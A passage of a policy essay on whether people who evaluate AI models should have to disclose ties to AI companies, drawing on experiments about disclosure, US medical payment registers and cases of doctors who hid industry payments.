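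People say they want to know about conflicts of interest. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* found that 63.5% of 1,005 Americans said it was at least somewhat important, when choosing a doctor, to know about paid lectures and expensive dinners. The question came right after a statement that such benefits can influence prescribing, which probably raised the figure. Awareness of disclosures was also low in a group surveyed outside America. *Awareness and Perceptions among Members of a Japanese Cancer Patient Advocacy Group* found that only ten of the group's 95 surveyed members knew that drug companies published their payments.

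Patients who do look may find nothing, because many countries let doctors opt out of disclosure. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a review, cites an estimate that only 55% of payments by value in the United Kingdom appear under an individual's name.

A register can also affect people who never open it. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, followed 1,388 of the respondents who had kept the same doctor. After the data came out, trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points (2.7%) on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with the three states where the information wasn't new. Trust fell whether or not the doctor had taken any money, and hardly any respondents knew whether theirs had. Kanter and colleagues suggest that news stories about the few doctors with huge payments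 (the median in 2015 was $201 a year) made people more suspicious of all doctors.

The fall is small, and the comparison group had only 144 people. But the same thing could happen to AI evaluators, since most people will hear about their ties through stories about the richest shareholders. Patients who knew that their doctor had taken *no* money trusted that doctor 1.56 points more, though only about 3% of respondents knew whether their doctor had taken money. An evaluator with no shares and no promises to a company should therefore say so instead of leaving the disclosure section out.

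### Regulators and the public

Cain expects disclosure to help "savvy repeat players", including managers in government agencies, because they may know how much to discount. A regulator who regularly reads evaluation reports fits this description. So did the journal reviewers, about 70% of whom had published more than ten papers, but the declarations didn't change their ratings. Their experience is the closest match to the regulator's, and the result suggests that expertise alone isn't enough for disclosure to help.

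The reviewers had no instructions for handling a disclosed conflict, and reviewers rarely learn which conflicted papers turn out to be wrong. A government could provide such instructions fairly easily, for example by requiring that ambiguous test runs be rescored when an evaluator declares large shareholdings. The official reading the results would then not have to guess how much the shares had affected the scores.

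Feedback is harder to provide. A testing institute could compare each evaluator's past verdicts with what later emerged about the models, to see whether those with ties were more lenient. This would require many evaluations, and there are few frontier models. Three rounds of feedback didn't help the students with the coin jars.

Members of the public are more like the coin-jar estimators and the patients, because they know much less than the evaluator and have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Most will never look at a declaration, and they feel little pressure to please evaluators they don't meet. The larger danger is that they will hear about ties in general and trust every evaluator a little less.

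In experiments on how laypeople use expert advice, Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased adviser improved their decisions most. Laypeople were also poor judges of when they needed one, so they may go without unless somebody provides one. A second evaluation by people without ties to the AI company would probably help lay readers more than a line in the first evaluation disclosing that its evaluators own shares in the company.

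## How disclosure changes the person who discloses

An evaluator who has to declare her shares in an AI company may act differently as a result, even if nobody reads the declaration. Having warned her readers, she may feel entitled to be more lenient, which psychologists call moral licensing. She may also engage in strategic exaggeration, praising the model more strongly because she expects readers to discount her praise. Both would make her report less accurate. Or she may sell the shares so that she has nothing to declare, which would remove a motive for bias.

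### Why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment inflated their advice more when they had to disclose their conflict. In Cain's follow-up with house prices, advisers with a conflict privately estimated the houses' worth at about the same average value without disclosure (about $203,000) as with it (about $204,000). But the prices they suggested to the estimators were $31,351 above their private estimates without disclosure and $51,562 above them with it.

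Disclosure hardly changed what the advisers believed, so they probably knew they were exaggerating more. An evaluator who did the same would know her summary was more favorable than her results justified. Readers could catch this if she had to publish her scores with the summary.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise the results in *The Limits of Transparency*. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected people who knew about the conflict to reject obviously inflated advice. In the moral licensing study, participants thought misleading someone with biased advice was less unethical if the conflict had been disclosed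 first.

These studies are good evidence that both motives exist, but they don't show how much of the extra $20,000 came from each. An adviser who is compensating for an expected discount gives the same inflated advice as one who feels the warning has freed her to be selfish. The licensing study also measured what people think of biased advice, not whether that opinion leads them to give it.

A further experiment could separate strategic exaggeration from moral licensing. Researchers could tell advisers that a computer will remove 30% of any inflation from their advice, whether or not they disclose. Advisers would then have no strategic reason to exaggerate more after disclosing, so any increase would point to moral licensing.

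Other experiments suggest that an adviser's reputation won't necessarily prevent this. Clients in Deck and Tracy's experiment rated their advisers, and the ratings curbed self-serving advice only when advisers did not have to disclose their conflict. Deck and Tracy argue that this is because disclosure leads people to expect self-serving advice. If clients already expect it, an adviser may also have less reputation to lose by giving it.

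Disclosure seems to work better when the people being advised soon learn the truth. Cain describes an experiment by Koch and Schmidt in which advisers knew the correct values, and the people they advised learned at the end of each round what their adviser had known. As participants gained experience, disclosure made the advice less biased. AI evaluators' verdicts can rarely be checked so clearly, because evaluators can usually defend a lenient verdict as an honest reading of ambiguous runs. Publishing the runs would at least let other experts challenge the verdict.

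### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

The advisers who valued coin jars and houses could not choose their incentives, but an evaluator can often sell her shares or turn down a consulting fee. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether having that choice matters.

The researchers first tested 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh, each made up of an adviser and a client. The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 of them were filled. The client saw only nine dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if the client's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers could not choose a different incentive. Those who had to disclose it overstated the number by an average of 92 dots, compared with 29 for those who didn't. Their clients overestimated the number by 100 dots, compared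 with 14 for the other clients.

With 101 new pairs, Sah and Loewenstein let each adviser choose between earning $5 if the client's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the $10 scheme, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and clients earned $1.73 instead of $0.71.

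A final experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers and students as clients. It added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose, and whose clients learned if they declined.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average overstatement by all advisers | 57 dots | 23 dots | 32 dots |
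| Average overstatement by those who accepted the conflict | 144 dots | 146 dots | 136 dots |
| Client's average pay | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

Nearly all of the improvement under mandatory disclosure came from advisers who refused the conflict of interest. Those who accepted it were about as biased as they would have been without disclosure.

A simple formula shows how avoidance and moral licensing can offset each other. If advisers without a conflict are unbiased, then:

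average bias = share of advisers with a conflict × average bias of those advisers

Mandatory disclosure reduced the share of advisers with a conflict from 39% to 16%. Those who still had one would have had to become about two and a half times as biased to cancel the benefit. An increase that large is plausible, since disclosure roughly tripled bias among advisers who had no choice about their conflict, but it didn't increase bias among those who had chosen theirs. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people more easily feel licensed to give biased advice when they can tell themselves they were honest about a conflict they couldn't avoid.

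The balance could be much less favourable for AI evaluators. If a disclosure rule led only one in ten evaluators who own shares to sell them, an 11% increase in bias among the others would cancel the benefit.

The advisers also gave up only a few dollars, while a former employee of an AI company might have to sell shares worth millions that she expects to rise. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters people more when the temptation is larger, because a doctor would find a free holiday more embarrassing to declare than a free pen. This may not hold in a field where large holdings are normal, because no single declaration will look shocking if most former Anthropic employees declare millions of dollars of shares.

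The advisers in these experiments also couldn't refuse to give advice. An evaluator who doesn't want to declare her shares could keep them and stop evaluating, which would be a loss to a field with so few experts.

She could also avoid the declaration and keep the benefit. Cain warns that people may go out of their way to avoid meeting the technical conditions for disclosure, even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. For example, if a form asks only about shares that belong to an evaluator, her spouse or her minor children, she could give her shares to a brother.

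Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure for clients, although the fall in average overstatement, from 57 dots to 32, was not quite statistically significant. All 65 advisers who refused the conflict disclosed that they had none, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed that they had one. The advisers knew that their clients would notice if they kept quiet. Outside the laboratory, people often miss this kind of clue. Sah and Loewenstein cite research on films that studios don't show to critics before release. These films earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't suspect that a film without reviews is bad.

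Readers of an AI evaluation may be just as slow to notice that it has no section on ties. A standard form would make a missing answer easier to see. It would also reward evaluators who have given up their ties. In the mandatory group, clients rated their trust in the advice at 3.9 out of 5 when the adviser had refused the conflict and 2.9 when she had accepted it.

### Disclosure as a reminder of duty

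Disclosure can reduce bias even in advisers who keep a conflict of interest. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports studies with money at stake in which the effect of disclosure depended on what advisers thought people in their position normally do. Disclosure made advisers more aware of that norm, whether it was to put clients first or to look after themselves.

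Members of the public who played financial advisers tended to become more biased after disclosing, because they saw self-interested advice as normal in finance. Those who played medical advisers tended to become less biased. Real financial and medical advisers also typically became less biased. Sah attributes this to professional norms that often emphasise the client's interests. Disclosure may therefore be less dangerous among professionals than the coin-jar result suggests, since the advisers in that experiment were students with no professional duty to the people they advised.

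AI evaluators are experts, and many want a reputation for neutrality, so they may respond like Sah's professionals. But their profession is young and has few shared rules about whom they serve. A norm of putting the client first could do harm, because the client may be the company whose model they are testing. A declaration form could therefore remind the evaluator, just before she signs, that her duty is to the people who will rely on her report.

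*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also recommends involving an outside party in disclosure. If evaluators went through the form with an ethics officer instead of only posting it on a web page, the officer could ask whether they need to keep their shares at all.

### Doctors and the Sunshine Act

Medicine offers a test of disclosure with real money and careers at stake. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 US health reform, requires drug and device companies to report what they give doctors, including meals, travel, and speaking and consulting fees. Companies began recording these payments in August 2013, and the government published the first data on its Open Payments website in September 2014.

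The companies have to file the reports, so a payment isn't left off the register because a doctor forgot about it. A similar law for AI could require companies to report which evaluators and officials own their shares or have promised not to criticise them.

Since patients hardly use the register, it has to work mainly by changing what doctors and companies do. Most of the evidence that disclosure can change their behavior comes from Massachusetts, which began requiring companies to report payments in July 2009.

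*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) used insurance claims from 2006 to 2011 to compare doctors in Massachusetts with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island. After Massachusetts's disclosure law, prescriptions of brand-name statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 46–54% relative to the neighbouring states. Prescriptions of brand-name antidepressants fell by 50–56% and those of antipsychotics by 31–32% (Medical Xpress, *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns*, 2020).

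These falls seem too large for a disclosure law to have caused on its own. Prescriptions of generic drugs fell too, although generic manufacturers rarely pay doctors. The University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* reports a 38–46% fall for generic statins. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors started monitoring themselves and diagnosed less freely, and Manchanda worried that some patients might now be getting too few drugs. But the data came from a single health insurer, so a change in its Massachusetts business could also have contributed. The result still held when the researchers tried other comparison groups and methods.

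Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin found a much smaller effect of the same law, which is more believable for a disclosure law. Their *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (2022) covers 5,730 doctors in five states and 262 drugs over four years. Doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after the law, compared with doctors elsewhere, especially if the drug had a large sales force. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which gives figures for a slightly smaller sample, puts the fall in prescriptions of marketed drugs at about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions.

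The fall began before Massachusetts released any data, so patients and hospital managers can't have caused it by reacting to the published payments. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. If so, this is the same avoidance that Sah and Loewenstein saw in the laboratory.

The Massachusetts law also banned some gifts and restaurant meals, which could have reduced prescriptions even if nobody worried about the register. But a voluntary industry code had set similar limits nationwide six months earlier, so the ban probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Massachusetts and other states.

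Chao and Larkin trace the fall mainly to doctors who had prescribed many brand-name drugs before the law. But UCLA Anderson Review reports no significant change among the doctors who received the most money after the law took effect. Both findings could be right, because a doctor who still accepts large payments when the public can see them is unlikely to care much about disclosure. Similarly, disclosure did not reduce bias in the advice of the advisers who accepted a conflict despite having to disclose it.

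Many doctors kept accepting payments. *Association of Industry Payments to Physicians With the Prescribing of Brand-name Statins* examined 2,444 Massachusetts doctors in Medicare's 2011 prescribing records and found that 899 (36.8%) had received money or gifts from industry that year.

The federal register seems to have had even less effect on payments. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021) followed $100 million of payments to 50,000 doctors from the makers of 16 brands of diabetes drug over 29 months. Because some states had disclosure laws earlier than others, they could estimate what would have happened without the register. On average, monthly payments didn't change significantly when the register went online. Payments may have increased for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more. One possible reason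 is that companies can also use a public register to see whom their rivals are paying.

This study could easily have missed some avoidance because it measured only the effect of publishing the data. Companies and doctors had known since 2013 that the payments would become public, and some may have stopped making or accepting them before the website opened. In Massachusetts, prescribing did change before publication.

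Still, the register did not end drug company payments to doctors. Guo and colleagues report that these totaled $3.6 billion in 2019, five years after the register opened. The total might have been higher without it, but most of the spending continued.

### Restricting ties instead

Some American teaching hospitals went further than disclosure and limited visits by drug company sales staff. Larkin and colleagues (JAMA, 2017) studied 19 of these hospitals in five states. They used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors there with 24,593 similar doctors who weren't subject to such limits. Before the limits, a typical promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. This share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 9%. Drugs that companies weren't promoting gained 0.84 points.

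| Policy | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts disclosure law, studied by Guo and colleagues | Doctors in neighbouring states | 31–56% fewer brand-name prescriptions, depending on the drug class |
| The same law, studied by Chao and Larkin | Doctors in four other states | About 4% fewer prescriptions of marketed drugs |
| Online publication of Open Payments | States with different disclosure dates | No significant average change in payments |
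| Limits on sales visits | Similar doctors without such limits | Promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by about 9% |

The 9% is a fall in market share and the 4% is a fall in the number of prescriptions, so they are not directly comparable. The hospitals also chose to adopt the limits, and may have been discouraging expensive drugs in other ways. But the limits seem to have shifted doctors towards alternatives, as a hospital would want, whereas in Massachusetts generic prescriptions didn't rise to replace the marketed drugs.

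Larkin and colleagues found significant changes at eight of the 11 hospitals that restricted both gifts and sales visits and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight hospitals. A ban on evaluators owning shares in a company they test would also need someone to check their holdings.

Chao and Larkin, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, think outright bans "may be necessary" to eliminate these conflicts completely. But bans can also slow the spread of useful information. The same article mentions research in which news of a drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties. AI evaluators depend on contact with companies even more than doctors do, so it would make more sense to restrict their shares, gifts and discussions about jobs than their access to models and staff.

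### Which ties a person can end

An evaluator can respond to a disclosure rule by ending a tie only if she has the power to end it.

| Tie to the company | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| Listed shares | The evaluator, once any lock-up ends |
| Shares in a private company | The evaluator, if the company allows a sale |
| Talks about a job | The evaluator, at any time |
| Promise not to criticise | The company, by releasing her |
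| Confidentiality agreement | The company, unless the agreement expires |
| Past employment | Nobody |

Disclosure is most likely to help with listed shares and job talks. If an evaluator knows in January that she will have to declare her shares in June, she has five months to sell them. Doctors in Massachusetts similarly had time to change their behaviour before the state published anything. A rule that applied immediately would reveal ties that people might have gladly ended if they had been given notice.

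A person who has signed a promise not to criticise her former employer is more like the advisers who couldn't refuse their conflict. She can declare the promise, if the contract allows it, but she can't cancel it alone. After declaring it, she may feel that her readers have been fairly warned and can't blame her for leaving criticism out of her report. The comparison is imperfect because the advisers in the experiments earned money by misleading people, while she would be trying to keep a promise.

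A disclosure rule could still discourage people from signing such promises, because an employee who hopes to become an evaluator would know that she might later lose work if she signed. But companies can make refusal very expensive, as OpenAI did when it threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity, so many people would probably sign anyway.

The rule might affect the companies more than the people who disclose. Less than a week after Vox revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, the company promised not to enforce them, although most of the people who had signed still had no public declaration to make. A company that knew its name would appear on every declaration might stop asking people to sign such terms, or release them more readily. A testing institute could add to the pressure by refusing to let people evaluate a company until it had released them in writing.

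## Declarations that were missing, false or ignored

Most laboratory experiments on disclosure left advisers no chance to lie about a conflict of interest, because the researchers controlled what clients read. In real life, a conflict can stay hidden because nobody asked, the person gave a false answer, or nobody checked. Sometimes the people in charge know about it and do nothing. American medicine has well-documented examples of all these failures.

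### Charles Nemeroff

Charles Nemeroff chaired the psychiatry department at Emory University. From 2003 to 2008 he led a study of five possible antidepressants from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) budgeted about $3.95 million for the study. Federal rules required him to tell Emory about any financial interest of $10,000 or more in a company that the study might affect.

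In October 2008 Chuck Grassley, the senator who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, compared Nemeroff's statements to Emory with GSK's payment records. *Payments to Physicians* (Grassley, 2008) quotes a letter of March 2004 in which Nemeroff told Emory that his only work for GSK, apart from speaking at national symposia, was chairing an advisory board for $15,000 a year. Three days earlier, GSK had paid him $3,500 for a talk about its antidepressant Paxil at a private club in Orlando.

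That June, Emory's conflict-of-interest committee found that he had failed to disclose potential conflicts and told him to keep his consulting fees from GSK to $10,000 a year. He agreed in writing on August 4. Between August 23 and 31, GSK paid him $14,000 for two restaurant talks and two teleconferences. A disclosure filed in March 2008 listed his GSK income for 2004 as $9,999, but GSK reported $171,031.

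Emory asked the right questions and caught him once, but his answers were wrong. The university then accepted his promise without checking it against GSK's records, and in October 2004 relied on it in telling him that he no longer had a conflict. Emory may not have wanted to look further, since about $1.35 million of the NIH money went to the university for overheads.

Nemeroff earned more than $2.8 million from drug companies between 2000 and 2007, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. *Sanctioned Psychiatrist Gets First NIH Grant in 3 Years* (Kaiser, 2012) puts the payments he failed to report properly at at least $1.2 million. He stepped down as chair, the NIH suspended a $9 million grant, and in December 2008 Emory barred him for two years from applying for NIH money. The NIH gave him a new grant in 2012.

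### José Baselga

José Baselga was chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. In September 2018, ProPublica and the New York Times reported that he had declared no industry ties in more than 100 journal articles since 2013, about 60% of his output. The federal Open Payments register showed that nine companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million between August 2013 and the end of 2017. More than $3 million came from the drug company Roche, mostly for his stake in a start-up that it bought.

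In 2015 he published an article in the New England Journal of Medicine about a trial that Roche had sponsored. He declared that he had "nothing to disclose", although 14 of his co-authors reported ties to Roche.

The hospital said Baselga had told it about his outside work, so it had information that the journals' readers lacked. Most of the money was listed in Open Payments, but many of the journals didn't check. Rita Redberg, who edited JAMA Internal Medicine, told ProPublica that her journal lacked the resources to check routinely and relied on trust. The American Association for Cancer Research warned authors they could face a three-year publishing ban for hiding ties, but had never imposed one. Baselga was a former president of the association and edited one of its journals.

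He said the lapses were unintentional and promised to correct 17 articles. ProPublica also covered his resignation from the hospital, which came within days of the first report. *Top Cancer Doctor Resigns as Editor of Medical Journal* (Thomas and Ornstein, 2018) reports that he resigned from his editorship under pressure in December. Enforcement was quick and severe once reporters had checked his declarations.

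### Payments after the vote

Science (2018) investigated money that the FDA's outside advisers received after they voted. It examined 107 doctors who had advised on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competing companies. Seven received more than $1 million.

The FDA's question was too narrow to reveal payments that advisers received after the vote. Advisers had to disclose any prospective employer, but not payments they expected. A broader question would have helped only a little, because many advisers couldn't have known years ahead who would pay them. Regulators need to collect a record of these payments later, or ban them for some time after the vote. Some medical organisations already ask doctors who write treatment guidelines to avoid ties with affected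 companies for a period afterwards.

These payments don't prove that anyone sold a vote, since companies and the FDA both want to work with leading specialists. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted on AstraZeneca's blood-clot drug Brilinta, told Science that the hope of later payments hadn't influenced him. AstraZeneca had declared more than $1.9 million of research funding linked to his name, but he said it went to Duke University for a study whose data monitoring committee he chaired.

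Science also found ties that existed at the time of the meetings or in the year before. Of the 17 advisers who later received the most money, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that they had support from competitors, and five of those had also acknowledged support from the drug's own maker. The FDA publicly noted none of these ties. Halperin said he had told the agency about his, but the FDA couldn't find his form. It refused to release another adviser's form on privacy grounds. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether advisers gave incomplete answers or the FDA knew about the ties and accepted them.

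The European Medicines Agency has no rule on later payments either, but it does investigate declarations, on its own initiative and after whistleblower tips. It also excludes advisers with current financial ties to the company whose drug is under review.

A committee's disclosure rule also stops working if officials take advice elsewhere. A researcher told Harvard Gazette (2025) that the current US administration had cancelled nearly all the FDA's advisory meetings and convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest.

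### How many authors leave payments out

Baselga's omissions were unusually large, but incomplete declarations are common. In *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026) looked up 683 authors from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of an American surgical society in Open Payments. They found that 165 had received more than $10,000 in the previous two years. Of those, 82 declared nothing and another 37 left out at least one company.

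*A Cross-Sectional Examination of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures of Physician-Authors* (Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues, 2021) examined disclosures by the first and last authors on 62 clinical trials published in two leading medical journals in 2017. Of the 106 who had received industry money, 86 left out at least one payment that seemed related to their article.

The share of missing declarations depends heavily on which payments researchers count. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* counted any total above $100 and found a very high rate of missing declarations in its sample of American doctors. But 54 of those who declared nothing had received only $100 to $1,000. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* counted only payments relevant to the research, and most authors in its sample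 had declared everything.

| Authors | Payments counted | Declared nothing | Left out at least something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical meeting | Over $10,000 in two years, from any company | 50% | 72% |
| Trials in two leading journals | Any amount, with relevance judged broadly | 31% | 81% |
| Pelvic mesh research | Over $100 in three years | 81% | At least 81% |
| Drugs for bowel disease | Relevant payments only | 13% | 23% |

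These percentages cover only authors who received payments of the kind counted. The samples also come from different specialties and years, so the kind of payment counted probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 23% and 81%.

Deciding which payments are relevant takes judgement. The journals' form required someone who wrote about one lung cancer drug to declare ties to any company working on cancer. Baraldi and colleagues applied that standard, and three of them, then in their first two years of medical school, judged which payments were relevant. A specialist might have counted fewer of them. The register also contains mistakes. One of the surgeons who wrote the 2026 study found payments listed under his name that probably went to someone else with the same name.

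The undeclared share can be much smaller when measured in dollars. *Behind the Paywall* found that 27 authors in two psychiatry journals had left out 14% of the $4.54 million they received. Nearly all the undeclared money had gone to the ten highest earners in each journal, so a journal could find most of it by checking a few people.

Discovery of an undeclared conflict of interest doesn't necessarily lead to punishment. In a large database of editorial notices, *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* (Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić, 2026) found 748 retractions that mentioned a conflict of interest, but only 32 that gave it as the sole reason. Retracting so few papers for this reason alone may be sensible, since an undeclared payment doesn't make the data false and a correction would often be enough. But the database doesn't record corrections systematically,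 so we can't tell from it how often journals make them.

### A second record for AI

Investigators caught Nemeroff and Baselga because the companies that paid them kept their own records. Without such records, researchers have to rely on what people have already made public, as Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) did in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a study of 295 articles about social media in leading journals.

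They found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the article. The most common tie was earlier collaboration with company employees, which is a weaker reason for concern than owning shares. But the method also missed many ties. When the researchers compared journal editors' CVs with public funding data, the public data covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, and it couldn't show shares or most consulting work.

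No public register lists the former employees who own shares in an AI company or have promised not to criticise one. Some venues that publish AI evaluation research don't require a declaration of interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that the ACL, the main association for research on language and computing, does not require authors to state conflicts of interest, although the same people must do so when they publish in journals.

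The companies have their own records of these ties. A private company has to keep track of who owns its shares, and its human resources department should have a copy of every exit agreement. A listed company may lose track of shares held through brokers, but it still has records of how many it granted and when they vested.

For each evaluator or official, a company could declare:

- the dates and nature of any job or contract
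- shares and options granted, vested and still held as far as the company knows, with option prices and limits on sale
- severance, fees, free use of models and matched donations
- any promise not to criticise the company, whether the signer may mention it, and the date of any written release
- the subject and end date of any confidentiality agreement
- job offers and current talks about a job
- payments and jobs in the two years after an evaluation.

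The last item covers the gap that *Science* found at the FDA, and it also matters for officials. *Science* traced 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on the 28 approvals and then left for new jobs, and found that 11 were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated.

Evaluators could file declarations with a regulator, which would send their names to the companies and check the replies against the declarations. The public would see only whether the two matched and any details the disclosure rule made public. Companies wouldn't have to publish their lists of shareholders.

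Chhabra and colleagues found checking extremely laborious, partly because doctors' names didn't always match the register. Employee records would make matching easier, and a regulator could check a random sample. If it checked one in five evaluators each year, someone who hid shares for four years would have a 59% chance of getting caught:

chance of discovery = 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

This assumes the company tells the truth. A company that benefits from a friendly evaluator may also want to hide their tie, so the duty to report would need penalties. Open Payments is mandatory but still has gaps. ProPublica noted that companies without an approved product didn't have to report, which left some of Baselga's start-up interests off the register. An AI register would probably miss shares owned by an evaluator's spouse, unless the spouse had also worked for the company, and it would miss friendships.

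### Mistakes and concealment

Someone who leaves a tie off a form may have misunderstood the question. Baraldi and colleagues took no position on whether authors meant to hide anything, and called the missing declarations a "process problem" rather than a "people problem". Readers can better judge an omission if they know how specific the question was and whether the person had told the truth elsewhere.

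Baselga had told his hospital about his work for companies and had disclosed some of his interests elsewhere, so his omissions look more like carelessness than concealment. He also argued that 62 of the articles described early research that didn't require a declaration. But a vague form doesn't easily explain why he declared "nothing to disclose" on a Roche trial.

Nemeroff has less of an excuse. Someone could honestly think that Emory's limit on his "consulting fees" didn't cover lecture fees, but that doesn't explain why his March letter left out the Orlando talk. By August he also knew that the committee had found his earlier disclosures incomplete.

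Many forms require people to declare only "relevant" interests. Chhabra and colleagues want medical societies to stop using the word, because it lets speakers decide what their audience needs to know. On such a form, an AI evaluator who once promised OpenAI not to criticise it, and who is now testing an Anthropic model, could honestly write "none", since the promise concerns a different company. But readers might want to know about the promise if her report compares the two companies' models. If the question were whether she had ever agreed not to criticise an AI company, she could not honestly leave it out.

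Specific questions also make a "no" more informative. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent researchers state that they have had no funding from, collaboration with or employment by any social media company, instead of the usual "no competing interests". If such a specific statement were false, it would be much harder to pass off as a misunderstanding, so an institution could reasonably punish it more severely than a blank on a vague form.

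Some people can't answer truthfully without breaking a contract. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI, for example, barred it from revealing who funded FrontierMath. A form could let people in this position tick "I am not free to answer", and the ethics office could then ask the company.

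## The argument for mandatory disclosure, premise by premise

Evaluators and policy staff should have to declare a tie to an AI company if four things are true of it:

1. The tie can change what a person concludes or says.
2. The people who rely on that person can't otherwise learn of it.
3. Telling them, or an ethics officer, leads to better decisions.
4. The gain exceeds the cost, and no better remedy makes disclosure pointless.

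The argument has to work separately for each kind of tie. It could succeed for promises not to criticise a company and fail for small shareholdings, in which case a sensible rule would require disclosure of only the promises.

### The tie can change what a person concludes or says

This is clearest for confidentiality agreements. An evaluator may reach the same conclusion with or without one, but the agreement limits what she can publish to support it. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was moving, readers got the conclusion without most of the best evidence.

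The evidence on whether owning shares biases people comes from medicine and shows only a correlation. Advisers with a stake in a drug's maker vote for its drugs more often. This may be because companies pay people who already like their products, but the correlation makes the possibility of bias hard to dismiss.

The evidence is thinnest for non-disparagement agreements. Nobody seems to have identified a case where one softened an AI evaluation, and Jacob Hilton doubted that OpenAI's agreement had constrained anyone's official duties. But OpenAI threatened to cancel people's equity if they didn't sign, so it presumably expected the agreement to affect what they said.

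"Can" is a low threshold, though, because an old friendship or a dislike of the chief executive can also change what someone concludes. A rule covering everything that might matter would produce declarations several pages long, which few people would read. A workable threshold is whether a competent manager who knew about the tie would assign the work differently or ask a second person to check it. Under that test, someone would have to disclose $2 million of shares but not a pension fund. They would nearly always have to disclose a promise not to criticise the company, although such a promise matters less if it exempts safety concerns, as Anthropic's policy now requires.

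### The people who rely on that person can't otherwise learn of it

Without disclosure, readers have almost no way to learn of a non-disparagement agreement. Only the company and the signer have copies, and a secrecy clause like OpenAI's may stop the signer from answering even if a reader thinks to ask.

Readers can often guess that someone owns shares. If an evaluator's CV shows several years at Anthropic, she probably left with a large holding, but the CV doesn't show whether she has since sold it. A rule requiring people to disclose shares may therefore most benefit former employees who no longer have any, because readers would otherwise assume that they do.

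Anyone who tests an unreleased model has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, so readers learn little from being told that one exists. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each past evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, and most OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership. A reader can infer from the label whether METR needed the company's cooperation, but not whether the company could remove evidence or block the report.

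A disclosure form should therefore ask something different about each kind of tie. Readers need to know whether someone has promised not to criticise a company, roughly how much any shares they hold are worth today, and what any confidentiality agreement lets the company do.

### Telling them leads to better decisions

The experiments on disclosure weaken this premise more than the others. Readers who learn of a conflict of interest often discount the advice by the wrong amount, and advisers who can't avoid a conflict may exaggerate more after disclosing it.

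These problems are most serious for shares, because nobody has measured how lenient evaluators who hold shares are. A reader can correct for a promise not to criticise without such a measurement, by no longer treating the evaluator's silence as good news. In the earlier invented example, that meant raising her estimate of the risk from 9% back to 30%.

When a confidentiality agreement keeps evidence from readers, they have to judge whether the missing evidence matters, and someone who has seen it can help. For example, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave for them, their materiality, and how they balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. An outsider could use the same four criteria to question an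 evaluator about redactions without asking for the redacted material.

Disclosure can also give false reassurance. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators own shares in the company they are testing. Another 30 own none but have close friends at the company or hope to work there. The disclosure form asks only about shares. Before reading the form, a reader should assume a 50% chance that a given evaluator has some tie. If the evaluator truthfully answers "none", the chance falls only to 30 in 80, or about 38%. A reader who takes that answer as proof of independence will trust those 30 people too much.

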